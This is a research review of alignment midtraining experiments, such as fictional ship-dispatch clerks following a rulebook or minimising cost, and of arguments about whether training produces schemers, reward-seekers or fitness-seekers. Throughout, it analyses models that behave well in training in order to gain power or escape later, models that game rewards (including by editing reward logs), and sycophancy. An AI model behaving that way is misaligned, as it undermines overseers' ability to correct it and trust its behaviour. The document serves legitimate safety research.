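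The later training in these studies mostly supported the documents or had little to do with them. The results are therefore evidence about whether a preference lasts, but not about how much contrary training it can withstand. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

### The ship-dispatch experiment

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a dose test in a fictional world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can be motivated by *Coin*, which is choosing the crew with the lowest total price, or by *Charter*, which is following a rulebook that doesn't include price. Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. The voyage goes to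 the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further rules break ties.

Since the Charter ignores prices, the researchers could change the prices to make the two motivations agree or disagree. They used three base models, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters and Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air with 110 billion, and trained each in three stages:

1. *Midtraining* used synthetic documents about clerks who follow the Charter or clerks who maximize profit, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Control models saw only ordinary text.
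2. *Instruction tuning* used about 100 million tokens of general conversations.
3. *Elicitation fine-tuning* used 8,192 dispatch problems, each with the chosen crew as the answer and no explanation.

When all 8,192 problems were ambiguous, midtraining largely determined what GLM-4.5-Air learned from them. On new problems where the motivations conflicted, the Charter-midtrained model chose the Charter crew 90 per cent of the time, and the Coin-midtrained model chose the Coin crew 92 per cent of the time. The control model chose the Charter crew 37 per cent of the time and the Coin crew 55 per cent.

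The researchers then replaced 164 of the ambiguous problems, or 2 per cent, with problems whose answers followed the opposite motivation. The Charter-midtrained model now chose the Charter crew only 13 per cent of the time, and the Coin-midtrained model chose the Coin crew 46 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues describe both preferences as reversed, but the second model still chose the Coin crew more often than the Charter crew, which it chose 38 per cent of the time. (The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.)

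The table shows how often models chose the Charter crew. Midtraining amounts count repeated passes through the documents.

| Base model and midtraining | Ambiguous data: Charter-midtrained | Ambiguous data: control | 2% Coin data: Charter-midtrained | 2% Coin data: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million tokens | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million tokens | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
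| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million tokens | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 1 billion tokens | 89% | not tested | 17% | not tested |

More midtraining did little to preserve the preference when fine-tuning included contrary data. For the 12-billion-parameter model, increasing midtraining from 1 million to 50 million tokens raised Charter choices from 18 to 65 per cent after ambiguous fine-tuning, but only from 7 to 9 per cent after fine-tuning with 2 per cent Coin data.

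Baines and colleagues also compare the two stages by number of tokens, but they give three different figures for the 164 conflicting problems (45,000, 80,000 and 180,000). The problems are 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so together they should contain between about 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, which makes the lowest figure slightly too small and either of the others possible. Only the answers counted towards the loss, and they make up about 2 per cent of the text, or at most about 4,000 tokens. The 190 million midtraining tokens are 47.5 million tokens shown four times. Because the two stages use such different kinds of text, the number of conflicting examples is a more useful measure of the amount of contrary data than the ratio of tokens.

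### The effect of each conflicting example

Log odds make these changes easier to compare. For the Charter-midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, the log odds of choosing the Charter crew fell from log(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 to log(0.13/0.87) = −1.9, a shift of 4.1, or an average of 0.025 for each of the 164 examples. The same calculation for the other GLM-4.5-Air models gives the following results.

| Midtraining | Conflicting examples favour | Choices that follow the opposite rule | Shift in log odds | Shift per example |
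|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Coin | 90% → 13% | 4.1 | 0.025 |
| Control | Coin | 37% → 5% | 2.4 | 0.015 |
| Coin | Charter | 92% → 46% | 2.6 | 0.016 |
| Control | Charter | 55% → 9% | 2.5 | 0.015 |

If training followed Bayes' rule exactly and the examples were equally strong evidence for every model, all the models would shift by the same amount, whatever preference they started with. Three of the four shifts are close to 2.5, so the Coin-midtrained model fits this prediction well. It responded to the examples at least as much as the control did, and ended near 50 per cent because it started further away.

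The Charter-midtrained model doesn't fit this pattern. Its lead over the control was 2.7 in log odds after ambiguous fine-tuning but 1.0 after fine-tuning with the conflicting examples, so the conflicting examples seem to have removed much of the effect of midtraining as well as adding evidence for Coin. Each percentage comes from 3,000 decisions but only one training run, so part of the difference could be due to the random seed.

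The shift per example is an average for one experiment and varies with the dose. At 0.025 per example, about 88 conflicting examples would bring the Charter-midtrained model to even odds if every example had the same effect. But examples had less effect on average at a much higher dose. When all 8,192 examples favoured Charter, the Coin-midtrained model's Coin choices fell from 92 to 1 per cent, a log-odds shift of about 7, or 0.0009 per example, compared with 0.016 at the lower dose.

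The average also depends on the model and the training settings. For the Charter-midtrained Gemma 3 12B in the first table, the average is 0.018. Each example appeared twice during fine-tuning, and a different number of passes or a different learning rate could change the effect of each example.

The shift produced by the same training also depends on the prices used in the test. In the main test, the Charter crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew on average. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the Charter-midtrained model chose the Charter crew about equally often at every price. After fine-tuning with 2 per cent Coin data, it chose it much less often as the price rose.

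Baines and colleagues found a similar curve when they repeated a dose test from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned midtrained versions of Qwen2.5-32B on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then replaced some of these with examples of bad behaviour. The rate of harmful actions in tests rose from 6 per cent with no bad examples to 31 per cent when bad examples made up 2 per cent of the data, and 67 per cent when they made up 20 per cent. Ten times as many bad examples produced less than twice the shift in log odds. Midtraining still helped, since the rate with 2 per cent bad examples was 65 per cent without it. A newer model, Qwen3-32B, was more resistant.

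### A weak preference or strong evidence

The ship-dispatch result could mean that midtraining creates only a weak preference, which a few examples can overturn, or that those examples were strong evidence. They made up only 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data, but the other 98 per cent fitted both motivations equally well, so every example that distinguished the two favoured the motivation that midtraining had opposed.

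A calculation supports the second interpretation. Suppose a clerk who follows one rule picks the other rule's crew by mistake one time in ten. When the rules conflict, a Coin clerk is nine times as likely as a Charter clerk to produce an example that follows Coin. An ideal Bayesian learner that was 90 per cent sure of Charter would be 50 per cent sure after one such example and 10 per cent sure after two. The Charter-midtrained model needed 164 examples to reach 13 per cent. By this standard, it responded slowly to the evidence, and the reversal does not show that its original preference was unusually weak.

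Another experiment fits the first interpretation better. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that were 80 per cent ambiguous, 10 per cent favouring Charter and 10 per cent favouring Coin. This mixture removed most of the effect of midtraining. If the only possibilities were a Charter clerk and a Coin clerk who both make occasional mistakes, the conflicting examples would have cancelled out and left the inherited preference intact. But the data also fit a third possibility, a clerk who sometimes follows each rule, so even a strong preference for Charter over Coin might not have survived.

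For a developer, how many bad examples a preference can withstand matters more than which interpretation is right. Mistakes in real training data can consistently favour the wrong motivation, for example if human graders tend to overlook the same problem. In this experiment, midtraining offered little protection against such mistakes.

The change would also be easy to miss, because it showed up only in the dispatch problems. Baines and colleagues questioned two Charter-midtrained models, one fine-tuned only on ambiguous data and the other with 2 per cent Coin data. Both answered questions on the rules with similar accuracy, recited the rules when asked how they would choose a crew, and expressed a similar preference for following rules over making a profit.

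### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

Developers also hope that midtraining will teach behaviour that fine-tuning never demonstrates. To test this, Baines and colleagues made sure that two of the Charter's seven rules for choosing a crew never decided the answer in fine-tuning. These were the weekly limit on voyages and a tie-break based on how often a crew had been passed over. The midtraining documents covered all seven rules. This time, all the fine-tuning examples followed the Charter where it conflicted with Coin.

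Both the Charter-midtrained and control models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On problems that depended on the other two rules, midtraining raised the share of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The midtrained models still failed on about half of these problems or more, even though no fine-tuning example contradicted the rules.

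Part of the improvement came from worked examples in the documents, since it shrank for both models when the researchers replaced examples of the two rules with general descriptions. In a separate experiment with Gemma 3 12B, they removed worked examples of every rule and fine-tuned on ambiguous data. The model chose the Charter crew 37 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent with worked examples and 22 per cent for the control. Removing worked examples from the Coin documents made almost no difference, perhaps because "choose the cheapest crew" is easy to apply from a description. Midtraining may therefore be least effective for behaviour that developers can describe but not demonstrate.

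Fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned earlier without contradicting it. Baines and colleagues midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language, then fine-tuned them on programs that used four of its unusual rules but not four others. In GLM-4.5-Air with the most midtraining, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76 to 91 per cent in tests that called for them, while use of the other four fell from 75 to 50 per cent. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a similar loss for a value. Training on 3,000 documents raised a measure of compassion for animals to 77 per cent, against 40 per cent in the comparison condition, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. A test of how much contrary data overturns a preference therefore needs a control with the same amount of fine-tuning but no conflicting examples.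 Without one, researchers would mistake this kind of loss for an effect of the conflict.

Baines and colleagues also checked whether midtraining changes what models learn from fine-tuning or simply adds a preference of its own. Following *Model Spec Midtraining*, they used documents that linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to American values, then fine-tuned models to like cream cheese. If T is how strongly a model favours the wider value, the test is whether

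[T(both stages) − T(fine-tuning only)] − [T(midtraining only) − T(neither)]

is above zero. The first bracket is the effect of midtraining with the cream-cheese examples, and the second is its effect without them. Across six models and two values, the difference was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases, marginal in one and not statistically significant in five.

### Replacing demonstrations with reinforcement learning

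In the ship-dispatch experiments described so far, the models learned from demonstrations. Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. They needed a model that could reason reliably, so they midtrained the pretrained version of Gemma 4 26B-A4B and added the resulting weight changes to Google's instruction-tuned version.

After ambiguous demonstrations, the Charter-midtrained model chose the Charter crew 40 per cent of the time and the control model did so 20 per cent of the time, according to the full results (the main text gives the difference as 34 points). After reinforcement learning on ambiguous problems without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the Coin crew. When the models could reason in writing, the Charter-midtrained model started with a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly during training. It sometimes quoted the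 Charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew.

Both motivations led to the correct answer on every training problem, so the reward would not have favoured Coin if the model applied both rules without mistakes. But if the model found comparing prices easier than applying the Charter, following Coin would have earned more reward. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they do not know whether the model forgot some of the Charter's rules or ignored them.

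Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of midtraining lasted through reinforcement learning, but their training environments targeted harmlessness, so the reward probably supported the values in the midtraining documents. Baines and colleagues relied on public descriptions of midtraining and caution that leading AI companies may have more effective methods. Their instruction tuning was also much shorter than a full public training pipeline and included no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

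## Arguing from the number and simplicity of possible goals

No experiment has yet measured how often training gives a highly capable model a hidden long-term goal, so some researchers try to estimate this by arguing from the number and simplicity of the goals that would lead to good behaviour in training.

The main worry is a *schemer*, a model that behaves well in training to gain influence for some later aim. A schemer that wants to make paperclips might answer every training question helpfully so that its developers release it unchanged. A model that wants to be helpful would give the same answers. The likelihood ratio between the two is then 1, so only the prior can favor one over the other. Counting arguments try to estimate that prior without measuring it.

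### Carlsmith's counting argument

Carlsmith considers a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands that it is in training. Its developers pretrained it and then trained it with human feedback on long, varied tasks. Such a model could do well in training for several reasons. It might have the goal its developers specified, or another goal that happens to earn the same reward. It might be a *reward-seeker*, which aims at the reward itself, or it might be a schemer.

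The strict version of the counting argument has four steps:

1. To earn high reward, a model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal that extends beyond the current training episode, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. So there are more possible schemers that earn high reward than possible non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

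Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version, which gives no count:

1. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, if scheming is a good strategy.
2. Without some further reason why training would avoid schemers, we should take the possibility seriously.

He admits that this version is "not especially principled". He puts the chance that such a model would be a schemer at about 25 per cent, a subjective estimate that also draws on other arguments. For example, a model might acquire a long-term goal before it understands its training, or turning the model into a schemer might be the easiest way for gradient descent to raise its reward.

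Both versions work only if scheming would help a model achieve its goals. It might not, because training could keep changing those goals however well the model behaves, or the chance to act on them could come too late or never. Scheming could still make sense for a model that wants AI systems in general to gain power, whatever their values. But this is a much more specific goal, so relying on it weakens the claim that almost any goal would give a model reason to scheme.

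### Simpler goals and extra reasoning

A related argument is that training favours schemers because their goals can be simpler. Carlsmith discusses a version by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Suppose the candidate models have the same knowledge and planning method, and differ only in their goals. If training favours simple models, it will favour the simplest goal that earns high reward. So many goals can motivate scheming that this simplest goal is probably one of them.

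Carlsmith estimates how much complexity this could save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts like honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. But a schemer has to understand honesty to pass as honest, so it can save only on the parameters that turn a known concept into a goal. Turning a concept into a goal might work like storing a pointer to it, and pointers to 2^50 concepts need at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal saves about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

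How much that saving matters depends on why simplicity matters. If a simple goal helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, saving 50 out of a trillion hardly matters. But if each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. Carlsmith finds the first explanation more convincing and says he has not looked deeply into the evidence for a simplicity bias in the prior.

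If training very strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce models with that goal even if every task was about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this. One could reply that concepts used often in training become simpler for the model to adopt as goals, but that would also favour the specified goal and the reward itself.

Schemers have a disadvantage too, because they have to work out that good behaviour now serves their long-term goal, and watch for chances to act on it. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of having a simpler goal, though both effects could be too small to matter. Developers could increase the disadvantage by giving models less time to think, or by making real opportunities to escape hard to tell from traps. To the extent that the extra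 reasoning lowers a schemer's reward, the disadvantage comes from the training signal rather than the inductive bias.

### The parallel with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay on the AI Optimists blog, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalize, so by that reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

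They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples. The share of these that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to calculate, yet the trained network generalized. Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Other researchers rewarded an image classifier for failing on extra images and got networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on a test, where guessing would score 50 per cent and ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent.

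Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, then draw a random chord. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. The chance is undefined until someone specifies how to draw the chord. Likewise, the chance that a "random" goal is of a particular kind is undefined until someone specifies how to choose the goal.

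The overfitting example refutes any argument that gives all functions equal weight. Mingard and colleagues' unbiased learner weighted functions equally and did no better than chance. But the parallel with scheming is incomplete. A network that overfits makes mistakes on an ordinary test set, while a schemer would pass, so good test scores are not evidence against scheming.

Carlsmith replies to the essay that a rough count can be reasonable even if a similar one has failed. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we can reasonably think he probably ate Chinese food. We might later learn that he also went golfing, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. A count would have misled us about his hobbies, but that is little evidence about his taste in food. Carlsmith also asks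 what Belrose and Pope would use instead of indifference when, say, any of 1,000 townspeople could be a murderer.

To rebut the hazy argument, critics need evidence that inductive bias disfavours schemers in particular. Belrose and Pope suggest two reasons it might. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make the long chains of reasoning in scheming hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it detects a subtle cue that it can escape.

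Neither reason is strong for current language models. They can carry out long chains of reasoning in writing, and a single word such as "not" can reverse their answers. Hubinger cites experiments in which researchers trained deceptive reasoning into models, and later safety training removed it from small models but not from large ones. However, the researchers did this on purpose, so the result doesn't show how likely deception is to arise by itself.

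### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger agrees that counting functions is a mistake, but argues that one should count the programs or algorithms that compute them. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose every possible 1,000-bit file is run as a program. If a program that draws a straight line needs only 100 bits, and the computer ignores the other 900, then 2^900 files draw the line. A program that memorizes 50 points on the line might need 100 bits of code and 500 bits of data, which leaves 400 bits to set its output everywhere else, so only 2^400 files do this. Those files may compute 2^400 different functions, while the line is a single function, but a random file is 2^500 times as likely to draw the line as to memorize the points.

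Counting programs therefore predicts generalization. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on the essay, argues that counting programs can also favour schemers, because a program that pursues whatever goal is in a certain part of its memory leaves that part unset, which makes it shorter than a program that specifies helpfulness. On this view, the counting and simplicity arguments are the same.

A toy formula shows what the result depends on. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, s the number of extra bits needed for the reasoning involved in scheming, and q the share of random goals that would motivate scheming. The intended model has to fix the g bits of its goal, while a schemer has to fix the s bits of extra reasoning and can have any suitable goal. The prior odds of a schemer against the intended model are then

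q × 2^(g − s).

If g is 50, as in Carlsmith's estimate for pointers, and q is one tenth, the odds are about 10^14 to 1 in favour of schemers when s is zero and about 10,000 to 1 against them when s is 60. Byrnes would expect s to be small, because anyone worried about highly capable AI already assumes it can plan and deceive. He accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, so a prior that penalizes long running times would count against schemers, though perhaps only slightly.

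Belrose and Pope's main answer is that gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size and structure, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Belrose adds that a prior which strongly favours short programs is not indifferent. Hubinger replies that he used programs only to show what was wrong with counting functions. He would be happy to count settings of a network's weights instead, but says nobody understands those well enough to do it.

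Both sides agree that the weights of a real network determine the right prior. Whether more settings of those weights produce schemers or helpful models is an empirical question. Belrose is right that nobody has calculated the answer, and Hubinger also accepts that there is little formal work on it.

### A million rare goals against one common goal

Even a correct count of goals would not settle the question, because some goals may be far more probable than others. The numbers in this table are invented.

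| | Number of goals | Prior probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Other goals, case A | 1,000,000 | 0.000000001 | 0.001 |
| Other goals, case B | 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.1 |

In case A, the intended goal is ten times as probable as all the others combined. In case B, the others combined are ten times as probable as the intended goal, even though the intended goal is 100,000 times as probable as any one of them. If every goal in the table leads to the same behaviour in training, the data will not change these ratios.

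In Mingard and colleagues' experiments on networks with random weights, complex functions dominated because there were so many of them, but only when the weights were large.

One reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* replies that friendly goals will make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals, unless someone deliberately builds in information that favours them. The post's author answers that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution routinely produces animals with legs. The author argues that training likewise adds a great deal of information about what people want, so the share of friendly goals in a neutral space is weak evidence about what training will produce. The same reader expects the details of training to determine the outcome almost entirely. The author accepts counting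 as some evidence, but would give it less weight the less it resembles the way developers actually train AI systems.

Experiments with agents offer a little evidence about how probability is spread over goals. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, agents missed the coin much less often after training that included a few levels with the coin in random places. A vast number of stranger goals would also have fitted those levels, as noted in another comment on the essay, so the agents' behaviour suggests that a few simple goals had most of the prior probability. Byrnes objects that these agents were incapable of scheming, and that the counting argument applies only to models for which almost any goal is a reason to behave well in training.

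### Whether goals can be counted apart from behaviour

Counting goals is easiest if a model has a *goal slot*, a separate part whose contents can change while the rest of the model stays the same. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce one. Networks trained as a whole for a task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts, and a planner that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information that its current goal doesn't need. They prefer to treat goals as summaries of behaviour. A model learns many habits, triggered by different situations, and people may describe some of them as the pursuit of a goal.

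They add that even an explicit goal inside a system may not describe what the system does. Suppose a hospital's planning software asks a language model for many treatment plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit, according to a classifier trained on past cases. If the software searches through more plans, it is more likely to find ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It will not start blackmailing patients.

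Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do help explain what people do. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there. An AI system that plans in a similar way could have goals in the same sense, even if it has no separate part that stores them.

If Belrose and Pope are right about goal slots, the assumption behind step 2 of the counting argument becomes harder to defend. Changing a model's goal would also change its skills, so many of the supposed schemers would do badly in training. But the possibility of scheming remains even if we talk only about behaviour. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well until it can safely escape are different functions, but they may differ only on inputs that training never covered. Belrose and Pope say we can predict a model's goals from the behaviour in its training data, but they don't say which patterns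 will dominate in unfamiliar situations, where a schemer would behave differently.

### The intended behaviour as the simplest explanation

Simplicity can also favour the intended goal. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) describes the hope that human feedback is close enough to what people want that the intended behaviour is the simplest way to fit it. This is more plausible for a pretrained model, which already has concepts such as honesty and only has to use them.

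As evidence, they cite Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes without seeing the right answers, and they corrected more if they had first trained on unlabelled text related to the task. This suggests that a familiar concept can be easier to learn than the errors in the labels.

The argument works well for random errors. Suppose graders judge 10,000 answers and get 100 wrong. Specifying which ones takes about 800 bits. If the errors are random, they have no shorter description, so a learner that looks for the shortest description gains nothing by memorizing them and can learn the intended rule.

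Suppose that the graders approve every wrong answer they can't check, and that these approvals account for all 100 errors. If a rule for predicting this takes 50 extra bits, learning it saves about 750 bits. The intended behaviour would then be more probable only if the prior gave it a further advantage of about 750 bits. Pretraining may not help much, because a model that has learned what honesty is has probably also learned what a grader is likely to overlook.

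Harris and colleagues accept this weakness and give *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear, as an example. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a related point about deceptive models, which can get a lower training loss than an aligned model by exploiting flaws in how developers specified the task. In such cases, the training signal favours the wrong goal, and the likelihood ratio between the two models is no longer 1.

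Harris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and approving it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the imagined evaluator was swayed. The model approved 47.4 per cent of wrong answers before training and 47.9 per cent afterwards. A model of this size can surely add single digits, so having the right concept was not enough to stop it approving wrong answers. But if the reward for approving a wrong answer averaged 1, the middle of its range, then approving and rejecting earned the same reward on average. The result would then show that an existing habit persisted under ambiguous feedback, and would provide little evidence about systematic errors.

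Other runs included a description of the evaluator in each prompt, so the model could learn when agreement was rewarded. When the test prompts described a strict evaluator, the rate fell to an average of 21.6 per cent, although the models from three of the nine seeds behaved as before.

### What random networks can contribute

Before any training, networks with random weights are more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones. This is the best evidence against giving every function equal weight, and it supports Belrose and Pope's objection to counting functions. It also supports Hubinger's proposal to count the ways of implementing a function, because the functions that random networks compute most often are those that many settings of the weights produce.

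Experiments on random networks do not establish whether schemers or helpful models have more prior probability. The networks' preference for simple outputs on seven-bit inputs fits both the argument that a schemer might have a simpler goal and the argument that a helpful model might need less reasoning. To decide between these arguments, researchers would have to measure both differences under the network's own prior, and an error of ten bits would change the odds by a factor of about 1,000.

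For a fine-tuned model, researchers would also have to measure the prior it inherited. Fine-tuning on ambiguous data can reveal part of that prior, as in the ship-dispatch experiments. But those experiments compared two rules that gave different answers on ordinary test problems, whereas a schemer would have every reason to answer such problems as a helpful model would.

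## Combining reward and prior to predict a model's motivations

Counting arguments compare goals that earn the same reward, so they deal only with the prior. But training also rewards some motivations more than others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines the two influences. It treats a model's decisions as the result of many motivations, each of which favours actions that the model expects to bring about some result. A motivation's *fitness* is how well the actions it causes lead training to increase its influence. Among equally fit motivations, the outcome depends on "implicit priors", a catch-all for everything except selection by behaviour. These mostly correspond to inductive bias.

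A model's motivation is what its behaviour aims at, which can be as broad as gaining power or as narrow as closing every bracket in a piece of code. The term does not imply that the network has a separate part for each motivation.

### How a motivation gains influence

Mallen and Shlegeris use the example of a coding agent. Its reward for each task is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from a reward model. They draw the consequences of the agent's actions as a causal graph, which in simplified form is

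actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results.

Reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens whatever in the network made the rewarded actions more likely, which gives it more influence over the model's behavior in deployment, when people use the model for real work.

We can estimate a motivation's fitness by finding its target on the graph and asking how much pursuing that target would increase the motivation's own influence. The answer depends on what the agent can do as well as what it wants. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can raise that number only by passing more tests, it will also earn more reward, and training will strengthen the motivation. But if it can edit the log file directly, it can raise the number without increasing the reward used in training.

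### Three kinds of motivation with the highest fitness

In this graph, three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward. Fitness-seekers, which include reward-seekers, want influence in deployment or something that leads almost directly to it. Schemers want something further along the graph, such as a world full of paperclips, and seek influence as a means to it. The third kind is a mixture of narrower drives, such as drives to pass tests or please the reward model, some of which may be active only in certain situations.

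Schemers, fitness-seekers and mixtures of drives can all produce the same behaviour in training but differ in deployment. A schemer will probably try to gain long-term power, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. A fitness-seeker is somewhat likely to keep doing whatever training would reward. A mixture's behaviour depends on the drives in it.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) divides fitness-seekers further. One type wants a high reward for the whole task. Another wants a high *return* on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting less:

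return at step t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task. If the discount factor γ is 1, every action in the task then has the same return, so the two types behave identically and training cannot favour either.

A third type, the *influence-seeker*, wants to be the model that developers deploy, even if this means giving up reward. Developers could tell it apart from a reward-seeker by truthfully offering the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, while an influence-seeker should decline. But if developers train against every model that accepts, they may select for influence-seekers or schemers.

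Unlike the other two kinds, a mixture of narrow drives may have no drive that applies to a new kind of task, even if the model knows which actions would earn reward. RL will then strengthen more general motivations, such as reward-seeking. This pressure could be weak if developers use only a few kinds of reward, because one drive for each kind might be enough.

### Why the intended motivation can be less fit

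Suppose that 3 of a task's 100 test cases mistakenly require the wrong output. An agent that wants to write correct code passes 97, while one that wants to pass tests can pass all 100. The three faulty tests are conflicting data that favour the unintended motivation. A reward model that overrates confident explanations would have a similar effect.

Developers can correct the reward or change the training instructions to ask for the rewarded behaviour. For example, they could tell the agent to pass the tests by any means. The second approach is called *inoculation prompting*, and it resembles the experiments in which explicitly asking for insecure code prevented broad misalignment.

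Lower fitness doesn't rule out the intended motivation. Training usually stops before behaviour is optimal, and a model cannot learn a way of cheating that it never tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think that, for this reason, many current models finish RL without learning some forms of cheating that would have earned reward. The intended motivation could also keep most of its influence if a few unintended drives control behaviour only where the intended one earns too little reward.

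### Which priors researchers have measured

The table lists the main priors that Mallen and Shlegeris discuss, with the evidence for each.

| Prior | Motivations it favours | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Those the pretrained model already had | Several, including the ship-dispatch experiments |
| Simplicity | One general motivation that works everywhere, such as reward-seeking or scheming | For functions in small networks, but not for motivations |
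| Counting | Schemers, because so many long-term goals lead to scheming | None |
| Speed | Narrow drives over reward-seekers, and reward-seekers over schemers | None for motivations |
| Loss of unused reasoning | Reward-seekers over schemers | None |
| Prominence in training | The intended motivation, if training documents describe it often | Midtraining experiments, with mixed results |
| Path of training | Those the model acquired early | Maze agents trained in two stages |

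The argument about unused reasoning is that a schemer needs to remember why it seeks reward and when to stop. If it never has to stop during training, that part of its reasoning may fade, leaving an ordinary reward-seeker. Fitness-seekers and schemers both have the advantage of a single general goal, but Redwood Research considers this argument a reason to expect fitness-seekers more than schemers.

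A preference for speed comes from the training signal when slow reasoning lowers the reward. But a transformer can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces each token, which could make long internal reasoning harder to learn even if the reward doesn't penalize it.

The evidence is best for the influence of pretraining. *Select and Improve* (2026) adds controlled experiments in which RL taught the model to use, for each kind of problem, whichever of its already learned reasoning patterns solved it best. When one kind of problem was more common in the RL data, its reasoning pattern became more common too. A pattern that spreads during RL may therefore have been present before RL began. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the influence of pretraining to shrink as developers use more RL, but they do not expect this of every prior.

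### A simple model of selection

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse selection mathematically. Suppose a model has several fixed strategies and uses strategy i with probability w_i. Let r_i be the average reward of that strategy, and let R be the average reward across all of them. Write w_i as exp(η_i) divided by the sum of exp(η) over all strategies, so that a higher η means a more common strategy. If training follows the gradient of the average reward in very small steps, η_i changes at the rate

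w_i × (r_i − R).

A strategy that earns more reward than average becomes more common. The factor w_i slows the growth of rare strategies, because training gets information about a strategy only when the model uses it.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every strategy with less than the highest reward, r*, eventually disappears, and that if two strategies share the highest reward, the one that starts out more common increases its lead. The difference η_i − η_j grows at the rate (w_i − w_j) × (r* − R), which is positive whenever w_i is larger than w_j and some worse strategy remains. An exact Bayesian learner would leave the ratio between two equally good strategies unchanged, but gradient descent in this model magnifies the inherited preference.

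They then trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" correctly answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were identical apart from the labels. RL on questions labelled A made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on those questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on questions labelled B. RL on questions labelled B had the reverse effect.

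The model still had the ability to answer, since the questions were the same under both labels. The experiment shows that RL can select among strategies a model already has, with large effects outside the training tasks. But the researchers built this model to consist of separate strategies, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary language models do.

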